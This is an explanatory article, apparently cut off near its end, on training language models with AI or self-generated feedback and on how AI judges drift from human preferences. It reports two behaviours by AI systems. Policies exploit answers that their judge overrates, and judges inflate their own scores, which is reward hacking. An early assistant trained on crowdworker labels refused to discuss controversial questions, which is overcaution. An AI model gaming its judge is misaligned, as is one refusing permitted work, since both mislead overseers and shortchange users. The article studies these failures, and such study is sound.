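# When self-evaluating AI systems drift from the preferences of the people they serve

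## How are AI systems trained on their own judgments, and what would count as drift?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, first learns to predict text. Its developers then adjust it by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. For several years, people supplied those scores or the examples used to train a scoring program. Today a model often supplies the scores, sometimes for its own answers. Researchers call this AI feedback, and they call it self-rewarding training when the same model writes and scores the answers over repeated rounds of training.

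The practice raises a question that people have also asked about critics, architects and academic disciplines, which is whether those who judge the work can increasingly disagree with the people it is for. Here, the judge is whoever or whatever scores the work, such as a music critic, a peer reviewer or a language model. The audience is the people the work should serve, such as listeners, residents, patients or users. Evaluative drift is an increase over time in the disagreement between judge and audience.

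### One round of self-judged training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran rounds of this kind with Llama 2 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. The model wrote four different answers to each prompt, then graded each answer out of five. An answer earned one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, and being useful. The fourth point went to well-organised answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", which is a house style more than something a user would ask for. The fifth rewarded expert quality. The model wrote a short justification with each score, and the researchers averaged three scores per answer.

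Suppose four answers to a prompt received average scores of 4.7, 4.0, 3.7 and 3.0. The best and worst answers became a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with one labeled better and the other worse. The middle two were not used. The researchers collected 3,964 such pairs without any person comparing the answers, then trained the model to make the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. They then repeated the process, using the updated model to both write and judge the answers.

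The model in training, seen as a producer of answers, is the policy. Earlier methods usually placed a second program between the labels and the policy: a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to give any answer a numerical score. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, set out the standard recipe. It rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that a labeller picks answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$ is

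$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If a reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that labellers will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they chose the other, in which case training adjusts the scores much more. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. A reward model therefore has no absolute standard of quality, and a higher average score from a newly trained one does not by itself mean better answers.

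With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to push the policy toward whatever scores highest. Developers hold it back with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tether. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

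A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits how much the reward model's errors can change the policy's behaviour. For example, the starting model might give a strange answer one time in a thousand, and the reward model might wrongly score it 3 when the ordinary answer gets 1. The best policy then gives the strange answer about 0.7% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and about 75% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$.

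The penalty for departing from the reference model keeps the policy close to its starting point, but the formula has no term for the preferences of the people the system serves. If each new round uses the latest model as its reference, the reference moves too, so the policy can end up far from the original model.

Yuan and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores each answer by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, roughly how much more likely the answer has become since the start, and fits the Bradley–Terry formula directly to the preference pairs. The tether is still included, as part of this score.

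### From human labels to AI feedback

In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid workers compare answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy learns from the reward model. This typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed part of that labour. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain English and used them in two stages.

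The researchers first gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. They had it criticise its own reply against a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite the reply, repeating this several times. They trained a fresh model on the final versions. That model then wrote pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and a model picked the better of each pair according to a principle. The researchers combined these AI judgments of harmlessness with human judgments of helpfulness to train the reward model for a final round of reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

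In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human labels on equal terms, which Constitutional AI had not done. They trained two sets of policies that differed only in whether people or Google's large PaLM 2 model had labelled the pairs. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) On summaries of Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback policy. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. The two policies were level when compared directly with each other. On harmlessness, evaluators judged 88% of the AI-feedback policy's replies harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the starting model.

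The experiment also measured how often the AI labeller chose the same answer as the human labeller. On summaries they agreed 78% of the time, about as often as two people labelling the same data (73–77%). This comparison favours the model a little, because Lee and colleagues tested it on pairs where the human labeller had expressed high confidence, and those are presumably easier. Agreement peaked at 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness.

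More surprisingly, a policy also improved when it learned from a poor judge. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Evaluators still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. The figure for the policy trained on the large labeller's labels was 71%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but errors in the same direction do not, and an agreement rate doesn't show which kind a judge makes.

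In one test on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and evaluators preferred the trained version 66% of the time. This is self-improvement in a strict sense, though the judge stayed frozen while the policy learned. In the 2024 work, the judge changed too.

### The self-rewarding algorithm and what it achieved

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset. Open Assistant also contains several human-written answers per prompt, ranked by people. To get examples of good judging, the researchers had a model score those answers and kept the evaluations whose order matched the human ranking. This gave 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing. Fine-tuning on both the good answers and the judging examples produced $M_1$, the first model in the loop.

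1. A fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The current model, $M_t$, writes four answers to each prompt.
3. $M_t$ scores each answer out of five, three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. If all four tie, the prompt drops out.
5. DPO on these pairs turns $M_t$ into $M_{t+1}$, which takes over both jobs.

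The researchers ran the loop twice, producing $M_2$ and then $M_3$. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 9.9% for $M_1$ to 15.4% for $M_2$ and 20.4% for $M_3$. The researchers also found improvement in a small human evaluation, in which they judged answers to 50 prompts themselves without knowing which model had written which. Mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved. The average answer grew to 2.3 times its original length, and since judges of many kinds tend to favour longer answers, some of the measured gain may be due to length.

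To check whether the judge stayed close to people, which matters most for drift, Yuan and colleagues measured how often the model ordered two held-out answers the way human rankers had. Agreement was 65.1% before the model trained on any judging examples and 78.7% after it trained on human-ranked ones. Two rounds of self-training then raised agreement to 80.4% and 81.7%. Agreement with people therefore rose while the model trained on its own judgments, but more than four-fifths of the total improvement came from the step that used human rankings. The wording of the marking scheme had a larger effect than either training step. With a different five-point prompt, the same early model agreed with the human rankers 26.6% of the time instead of 65.1%. The lower figure is below chance, presumably because the scale produced many ties.

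Six months later, an overlapping team tried to train the judge deliberately. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) worried that the earlier method taught the model to answer better without teaching it to judge better, so that progress would stall or the policy would learn to exploit its judge. The model already answered prompts as an actor and scored the answers as a judge. They added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. These comparisons also become preference pairs, which are used to train the model to judge. The team also favoured shorter answers where scores were close, which stopped answers from growing longer.

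After four rounds of training, the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval. The older self-rewarding method, with the same length control, reached 35.5%. Agreement with human rankings did not follow the same pattern.

| Agreement with human rankings | Before judging examples | After judging examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
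|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, 70B model (Yuan and colleagues) | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% | – | – |
| Self-rewarding, 8B model (Wu and colleagues) | 62.8% | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Meta-rewarding, 8B model (Wu and colleagues) | 62.8% | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Rounds here count self-training only. The two papers score ties differently, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. In the smaller model, agreement with people peaked at the second round and then fell back to where it had started, or slightly below, while the benchmark scores that GPT-4 awarded kept rising. Wu and colleagues suspect that agreement fell because the human rankings cover answers that people wrote, while the judge had by then been trained only on answers that a model wrote. They also found that the meta-judge had a bias towards higher scores.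 By the second round, when two judgments gave different scores, it picked the higher one 98% of the time, and they stopped training the judge after that round.

Both test sets cover about 190 prompts, which yields roughly 500 or 600 pairs, so chance alone shifts a percentage by around two points. The meta-rewarding judge's agreement with people dropped by more than five points in the first round and rose by nearly nine in the second, a jump that is hard to attribute to chance. After four rounds, though, it was almost exactly where it had begun. Under plain self-rewarding, agreement rose three points overall in the larger model and fell about two in the smaller one, and both changes are near the limit of what such a test can detect. A few rounds of self-judgment therefore seem to have left the judges neither visibly worse nor reliably better.

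### What developers use now

Those four papers are old by the standards of the field, though their components are still in use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces a line from AI-made preference labels, through the use of language models as general-purpose graders, to rubrics, which have become a leading method for tasks without a checkable answer.

A rubric is a list of written criteria, often specific to one prompt, with a weight for each. The reward is the weighted sum

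$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the judge's mark for answer $y$ on criterion $c_k$. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give 0.5 for a correct dose, 0.3 for naming the warning signs and 0.2 for plain language. An answer with the right dose in plain language that omits the warning signs would score 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the verifiable reward, a score from a check outside the model such as a unit test or a reference answer, as the special case of a rubric with one criterion and a weight of one. The two also work together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training that combined verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones and did better than either alone.

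Rubrics have reached large production models. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of four Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the reports document the practice only in part. GLM-5's developers, for example, list expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long conversations among their criteria for chat and role-play. A model can both write the criteria and apply them. In self-critique methods, the most direct successors to the 2024 work, the model applies written criteria to its own answers. In self-evolving methods, the criteria themselves change as the policy changes. Shan and Shao warn that coupling the criteria and the policy in this way risks feedback loops.

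Other methods use no criteria. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys rewards that come from the model's own consistency or confidence. In the majority-vote version, the model answers one question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. Suppose it answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets 42 on five of them. Those five get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. A widely used training rule, group relative policy optimisation, then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, so each 42 gets a push of about +0.77 and each dissenting answer a push of about −1.29, whether or not 42 is right.

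Confidence rewards work on a similar principle, but they reward the model for concentrating its probabilities on few options. A model split 90 to 10 between two answers has an entropy, the usual measure of spread, of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split, and it receives a higher reward because its entropy is lower. Such methods work to the extent that the model's confident or frequent answers are correct. Majority-vote training can collapse over many rounds. Yang and colleagues observe that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors as it depends less on independent evidence, and they list "feedback drift" among the risks.

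### Why developers replace human labels

The plainest reason to use AI labels is cost. Lee and colleagues estimate that they cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Human labels are also noisier than people often assume. In a 2022 Anthropic study described by Wang and colleagues, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Human labels are hard to inspect, too. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can work out what tens of thousands of labels jointly reward by reading them, while ten principles are few enough for anyone to read and object to individually.

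Self-judgment might also reduce drift rather than cause it, because reward models go stale. A reward model learns from answers that the policy gave at the start. As the policy improves, its answers look less like those early ones, and the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. Fresh human labels every week would fix this, but they are expensive. A judge that improves along with the policy might fix it for less money.

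Yuan and colleagues make the most ambitious case, arguing that a system meant to exceed human ability needs feedback that exceeds human ability, and that a reward model fitted to human preferences may cap the policy at the labellers' level. This is partly right, but the cap is higher than the labellers' own skill, because they can recognise a good answer without being able to write one, just as a diner can judge a meal without being able to cook. The cap matters more when good answers are also hard to recognise. Yang and colleagues note that reasoning traces keep getting longer and that evaluators working at the edge of their expertise may themselves need a model's help to find errors. Human labels therefore run out at some point, but the argument does not establish that the model's own judgment is any good beyond it, and there are no human labels left to check that judgment against.

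Human and AI feedback are also more similar than their names imply. Even in ordinary RLHF, the policy learns from a reward model, and people influence it only through the data used to train that model. Methods differ in how often and how directly they return to human judgment.

### Measuring drift

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. The quality of the training then depends on how well the model's probability matches the person's. Drift is a change in that match, so detecting it requires measuring the match repeatedly.

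One workable definition of drift by round $t$ is $D_t - D_0$, where $D_t$ is the share of answer pairs on which the judge picks a different answer from the majority of a panel. The pairs come from the policy at round $t$, and the panel is a fresh one drawn from the audience, made up of people whose opinions have never been used in training. Lee and colleagues' agreement rate is close to $1 - D_t$, with a single labeller in place of a panel, but they measured it only once, before training.

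A rise in $D_t$ matters more than its level. People disagree with one another about a quarter of the time even on summaries, so a judge at 25% might simply resemble one more person. Detecting a rise takes a lot of people, though. With 1,000 pairs per round and disagreement starting near 22%, a rise smaller than about four points could easily be chance. None of the 2024 judges in the table above changed by that much from the start of self-training to the end, although the meta-rewarding one changed more between rounds.

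The answers used to test a judge must also be current. In the Anthropic study with the 63% agreement rate, researchers split their human preference data in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained policies using one model as the judge and the other as a check. The two gave similar scores early on, but at high reward the training judge scored the policy higher than the check did. The training judge had not changed, but the policy had begun producing answers that it scored wrongly. A test on old answers would have missed this, so it makes sense to test the judge both on a fixed set of answers, to detect changes in the judge, and on current answers, to see whether it still fits the work it has to score.

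Shan and Shao propose a different measure, which they call semantic drift. They take a fixed set of answers, have the judge score them on a criterion at the start and again at round $t$, and compute

$$\text{Drift}(c_k,t) = 1 - \text{corr}\big(s_t(c_k,x,y),\; s_0(c_k,x,y)\big).$$

The measure is zero when the judge ranks the answers exactly as it did before. It needs no new human labels, so it is practical to run every round, but Shan and Shao say that nobody has yet validated it. Unlike $D_t$, it shows whether the judge has moved but not in which direction.

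An example with four answers shows the difference. Suppose the audience ranks them A, B, C, D, and the judge initially ranks them A, C, B, D. The judge has one of the six pairs wrong, B and C.

| Judge's ranking at a later round | One minus rank correlation with its original scores | Disagreement with the audience |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D (no change) | 0 | 1 pair in 6 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.2 | 0 pairs in 6 |
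| C, A, B, D | 0.2 | 2 pairs in 6 |

The judge that never changes is stable but wrong. The other two have changed by the same amount, one to full agreement with the audience and the other further from it, so both have the same correlation with their original scores. Correlation can also miss a change entirely. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, the judge's average mark for answers from the same untrained model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. If every answer had gained equally, the correlation with the original scores would have stayed perfect.

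Shan and Shao recognize that a judge is a poor standard for evaluating itself, and suggest anchoring the scores to held-out human annotations or to a strong judge that stays fixed. Human annotations bring the measure close to $D_t$, but if the anchor is a fixed model, one still has to check how well that model matches the audience. The version without human annotations seems most useful as an alarm, with the panel called in when the correlation drops.

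### Three gaps

Much of the confusion about self-judging systems comes from running together three kinds of disagreement, which can move in opposite directions.

The policy–judge gap is the distance between what the policy produces and what the judge would score highest. Training is meant to close this gap, and a rising reward curve shows it closing. But the gap can also close because the judge has become more lenient, as those inflated scores show, even when the answers haven't improved.

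$D_t$ measures the judge–audience gap, which is where evaluative drift occurs. The training objective doesn't act on this gap directly, but training hard to close the policy–judge gap can widen it, because the policy will find any answers that the judge overrates, such as the strange one-in-a-thousand answer under a loose tether.

The remaining gap is between what people approve of now and what they would endorse on reflection. Anthropic encountered a similar gap before Constitutional AI. Its crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant trained on their choices often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. By the measure above, a judge that reproduced those workers' choices would have shown no drift. Bai and colleagues still regarded the result as a failure. When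 they evaluated the new models, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

That instruction was probably an improvement, but it reflected the developers' view of what people ought to want, and the evaluation did not test whether users would come to share it. A panel could in principle test this by voting on the same pairs twice, first on sight and again after using the assistant for a month or learning what the evasive answer had left out. If the second vote moved toward the judge's, a rise in $D_t$ would have been a sign that the judge's verdicts already matched what people would come to prefer, whereas if the vote did not move, the audience was right to object.

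## What do AI judges favour that people do not?

An AI judge can disagree with its audience before any self-training begins, and training then pushes the policy toward whatever the judge overrates. Researchers have compared AI judges with human readers and specialists on fiction, poetry, literature reviews and research plans, mostly in 2025 and 2026. Each comparison measured the disagreement once, so it approximates $D_0$, the disagreement before any drift.

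### Ornament and nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how OpenAI's models rate prose that sounds literary but means very little. He started with a plain text about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made it steadily more far-fetched, adding bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and had the models rate each version's literary quality out of ten. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, covers his results for models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. One phrase that scored well began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash".

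Besides affecting the models' taste in fiction, nonsense of this kind could raise or lower their assessment of an argument when Heilig added it to one.

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI at Cambridge who was not involved in the research, told AFP it wasn't clear to him that people are so very different. An older experiment partly supports him. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) gave language models a test psychologists had already run on people, which asks how profound various statements are. Some were mundane, some were motivational, and some were grammatical strings of impressive words with no real meaning. People rated the nonsense as more profound than the mundane statements, just as Heilig's models rated his nonsense above the plain text. But people gave the nonsense an average of 2.56, below the scale's midpoint of 3, while GPT-4 leaned toward calling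 it profound. The models' ratings came close to people's when the prompts included a few worked examples.

So preferring nonsense to a plain sentence doesn't by itself distinguish a model from a person. Readers would have to score Heilig's sentences too before anyone could tell how far the GPT-5 models' preferences differ from theirs.

The fiction that models write also tends to be too ornate. The writer nostalgebraist, whose analysis Scott Alexander discusses in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, found that stories by R1, a model DeepSeek released in early 2025, were full of what he called "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that grab attention at once. Many of these phrases join something abstract to something concrete. In one story, a jar of a boy's laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards like amber. Several companies' models use the same devices, along with a small stock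 of images such as shadows, echoes and whispers.

Alexander suspects that the models learned to write this way from human raters, who had little training and compared many samples quickly. Such a phrase briefly sounds literary before the reader notices that it is empty. He infers this explanation from how such models are usually trained, and no experiment has tested it. If he is right, readers voting at first sight would favour the same writing as the AI judge, and would disagree with it only on a second reading or after seeing similar phrases in many stories.

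### Stories and poems that people ranked

A much larger comparison, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), uses votes from ordinary readers. Its stories were written by people and come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post fiction in response to prompts and readers vote for what they like. The researchers paired stories with clearly different vote counts and asked AI judges to pick the more popular one. The winner in every pair was posted later, so it couldn't have won just by being online longer. The researchers also balanced the pairs for length, because the longer story had originally won 65% of the time.

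On the 2,480 test pairs, the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters 73% of the time. Small open models agreed 56–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Some of the shortfall came from a lack of information about this audience, since a reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 78% after training on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum.

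When the researchers trained judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, accuracy fell to 72%. The researchers also read 50 pairs to see what the voters had liked. The winners often had a twist, a good joke or wordplay. Many losers were dry or confusing, but grammatical mistakes seldom explained a loss.

The follow-up with new readers is less encouraging. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained reward model picked the best and the worst. Those pairs should have been easy to judge, but 46 crowdworkers preferred the model's top pick only 56.4% of the time. The crowdworkers may have had different tastes from the forum's voters. The reward model was also fitted to human stories, so it was probably less reliable on machine-written ones, which are what it would have to score in training.

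AI judges do better when the differences in quality are large. Birger Moëll gave a DeepSeek reasoning model 30 texts from six tiers, ranging from canonical literature to anonymous forum posts, and it placed 79.3% of them in the right tier. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising passages from famous novels rather than judging their prose.

AI judges can also miss faults that specialists notice. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) had three models write poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, which follow strict formal rules, and compared AI scores with those of human experts. The AI judges gave the Gemma and Qwen models nearly equal scores, while the experts gave Qwen's poems 4.53 on average and Gemma's 3.76. Gemma's poems scored 4.56 for keeping to their themes but only 1.72 for prosody, because they repeatedly broke the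 rules and sometimes included English words. All the AI judges overlooked these faults, so averaging their scores would not have exposed them.

### Expert work

In professional writing, AI judges seem to favour analyses that state things explicitly. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026) compared two ways of having a model analyse a collection of documents. The baseline used a single prompt. The structured version used a series of prompts instructing the model to look for unstated assumptions, gaps and patterns, and to challenge its own conclusions. The experiment covered 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

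Claude Opus 4.6 scored the structured analyses 15.6% to 32.0% higher than the baseline, depending on the field. GPT-5.2 scored them 9.4% to 25.3% higher, and the open model GLM-5 scored them 7.6% to 26.9% higher. Four specialists then compared the outputs without knowing which was which. Two preferred the baseline for its concreteness and factual discipline, one preferred the structured version for its deeper inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

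The AI judges favoured the structured analyses most strongly for making unstated assumptions explicit. The specialists who preferred the baseline thought everyone in the field already knew those assumptions. Specialist literature often leaves out what its readers can take for granted, so a model that writes it down makes the text more explicit without telling them anything new.

Four specialists are a very small sample. Even if 60% of all specialists favoured the structured version, a sample of four would include at most one of them about 18% of the time. But the specialists' split is much harder to reconcile with the models' near-unanimity. When the researchers dropped the scoring criteria and asked two families of models which analysis they preferred, the models chose the structured one in 96.2% of comparisons. If each specialist had been that likely to choose it, a panel of four would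 have had only one supporter less than once in 4,000 tries.

A test of scientific judgment found a similar difference over novelty. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them alone from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the recorded choice 77% of the time.

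Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the nineteen models, at 60%, and the rest were within the range of chance. Fable 5's score may also be luck. On 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, and if nineteen models guessed independently, at least one would score above that range more than a third of the time. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as the researchers let it reason for longer, which is some evidence that it wasn't guessing. Of the models released after Fable 5, Kimi K3 scored highest, at 59%.

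Baig and colleagues also examined why the models erred. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody had designed tests for. The instructions told judges not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, sixteen of the nineteen models agreed with the researchers less than half the time. Hiding the question raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across five leading models, although there were only 18 such pairs.

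The researchers then asked those five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. They correlated these answers with both the models' and the humans' overall choices.

| Model | Importance and the model's choice | Importance and the researchers' choice | Novelty and the model's choice | Novelty and the researchers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
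| Opus 5 | 0.83 | 0.07 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.74 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The models chose what they rated important and gave novelty almost no weight. Yet their novelty ratings predicted the researchers' choices moderately well. The models could detect, at least roughly, a quality that the researchers valued, but hardly used it when choosing. That might be easier to correct than an inability to detect it.

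The models may have been right about importance and the researchers wrong. TASTE can't settle this, because it measures agreement with people, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful results. *TastyBench* (2025) instead tested how well models predict the speed at which papers gather citations, which doesn't depend on a panel's opinion. Models did poorly at this too, though *TastyBench* acknowledges that citation speed may be a flawed measure of good research.

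### Text that resembles the judge's own

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or similar ones, higher than their quality warrants. A judge that prefers its own answer because it is better is not biased, so a test for self-preference needs a separate measure of quality.

In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and an AI judge, a Qwen model, assessed the same literature reviews, some written by people and some by machines. The experts ranked the human drafts first, but the Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for drafts by GPT-5.2. A 400-point lead in Elo means odds of ten to one, so with a lead of more than 2,000, GPT-5.2's drafts would win practically every comparison. The judge was reasonable at the narrower task of checking whether a review covered the expected papers, where its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with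 the experts'. It had much more trouble telling good analysis from statements that were plausible but wrong.

Qwen and GPT-5.2 come from different companies, so this is a preference for machine writing in general more than for the judge's own work. Similarly, Laurito and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that language models choosing between products, papers or films tended to pick the ones that a model had described.

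The usual explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of a word, given what comes before it. Perplexity summarises how surprising the model finds a whole answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big).$$

An answer has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 8 if it gives every token a probability of one eighth. The hypothesis is that a judge scores the answer with lower perplexity higher even when people consider the two equally good. A model's own answers almost always have low perplexity because it produces them by choosing likely tokens. Other models learned from much of the same text, so their answers tend to have low perplexity too.

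Testing this takes care, because clear, conventional prose is both more predictable and often better. Familiarity also doesn't explain everything that AI judges overrate. Any language model should assign a very low probability to Heilig's strangest phrases, so the models that praised them were presumably responding to the literary vocabulary.

*Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a general preference for machine writing. The study used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau retells one incident on a bus in 99 ways. Haverals and Martin had GPT-4 write its own version for 30 of the styles, then asked 556 people and 13 models whether Queneau's version or GPT-4's better matched the style. Some participants saw no author labels, some saw accurate ones, and some saw the labels swapped.

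| Share choosing the AI version | No labels | Accurate labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions and the models had no preference. Swapping the labels shifted people's preferences by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3, in both cases toward the version labelled as human-written. All 13 models showed the bias, and it persisted when the researchers changed the labels to "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". In a second experiment, 14 models judged stories written by all 14, and the average effect was 25.8 points. *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) also reports a preference for human authorship.

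These results are compatible with those from the literature reviews, because a judge can favour text labelled as human and still prefer machine prose when it responds to the writing itself. It is harder to explain why the models showed no preference when the texts were unlabelled. They may have been trained on Queneau's well-known book, which would make the human text familiar too, whereas a scientist's new literature review would be unfamiliar.

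Label bias probably matters little in self-rewarding training, where one model writes all the candidate answers and nobody labels them as human or machine. A general preference for machine prose would also cancel out, since every candidate benefits from it. But a judge that prefers more predictable, ornate or explicit answers would still favour some candidates over others.

### One measurement, and people who disagree

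None of these experiments followed a judge through training on its own verdicts, so none measured drift. The models in TASTE came out between October 2025 and August 2026, but their scores can't be treated as results from successive rounds of such training, because the models are separate products from eight companies and were trained in different ways.

The human preferences in each comparison also vary more than a single percentage suggests. Reddit voters, paid crowdworkers and hand surgeons are different audiences, and a judge could move closer to the preferences of one group while moving away from those of another. People may agree very little even within one small profession. Before discussion and filtering, the safety researchers in TASTE agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time, barely above chance. A model that matched one researcher's preferences half the time would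 have agreed with that researcher almost as often as a typical colleague did.

In 17% of the disagreements between researchers that Baig and colleagues classified, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful reading would not resolve those differences. The researchers also had only about six minutes per proposal on the first pass. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

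Agreement with outside researchers rose after pairs discussed their judgments, but averaging their scores did not raise it. Among confident judgments, agreement was 59% before discussion and 57% when Baig and colleagues averaged each pair's separate scores. After discussion, the researchers who were still confident reached 68%. TASTE therefore holds models to preferences that the researchers formed partly by arguing with each other, and a survey of their first impressions would have set a different standard.

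## What happens over many rounds of training on a model's own judgments?

Most researchers who have followed a judge through repeated rounds of training used mathematics or science questions, because they can check the judge against known answers after every round without recruiting a panel. Correctness is also a fair stand-in for the audience's preferences, since people who ask such questions want the right answer. The main measure is the judge–truth gap, which is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct.

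### Rising approval, flat accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a self-rewarding loop on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The main policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them itself, from 0 to 1, without seeing the correct answer. Answers that scored 0.5 or more counted as accepted. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and used DPO to train the model to prefer the accepted ones. Zhou kept another 1,319 questions out of training as a sealed judge, to test whether apparent improvements were real.

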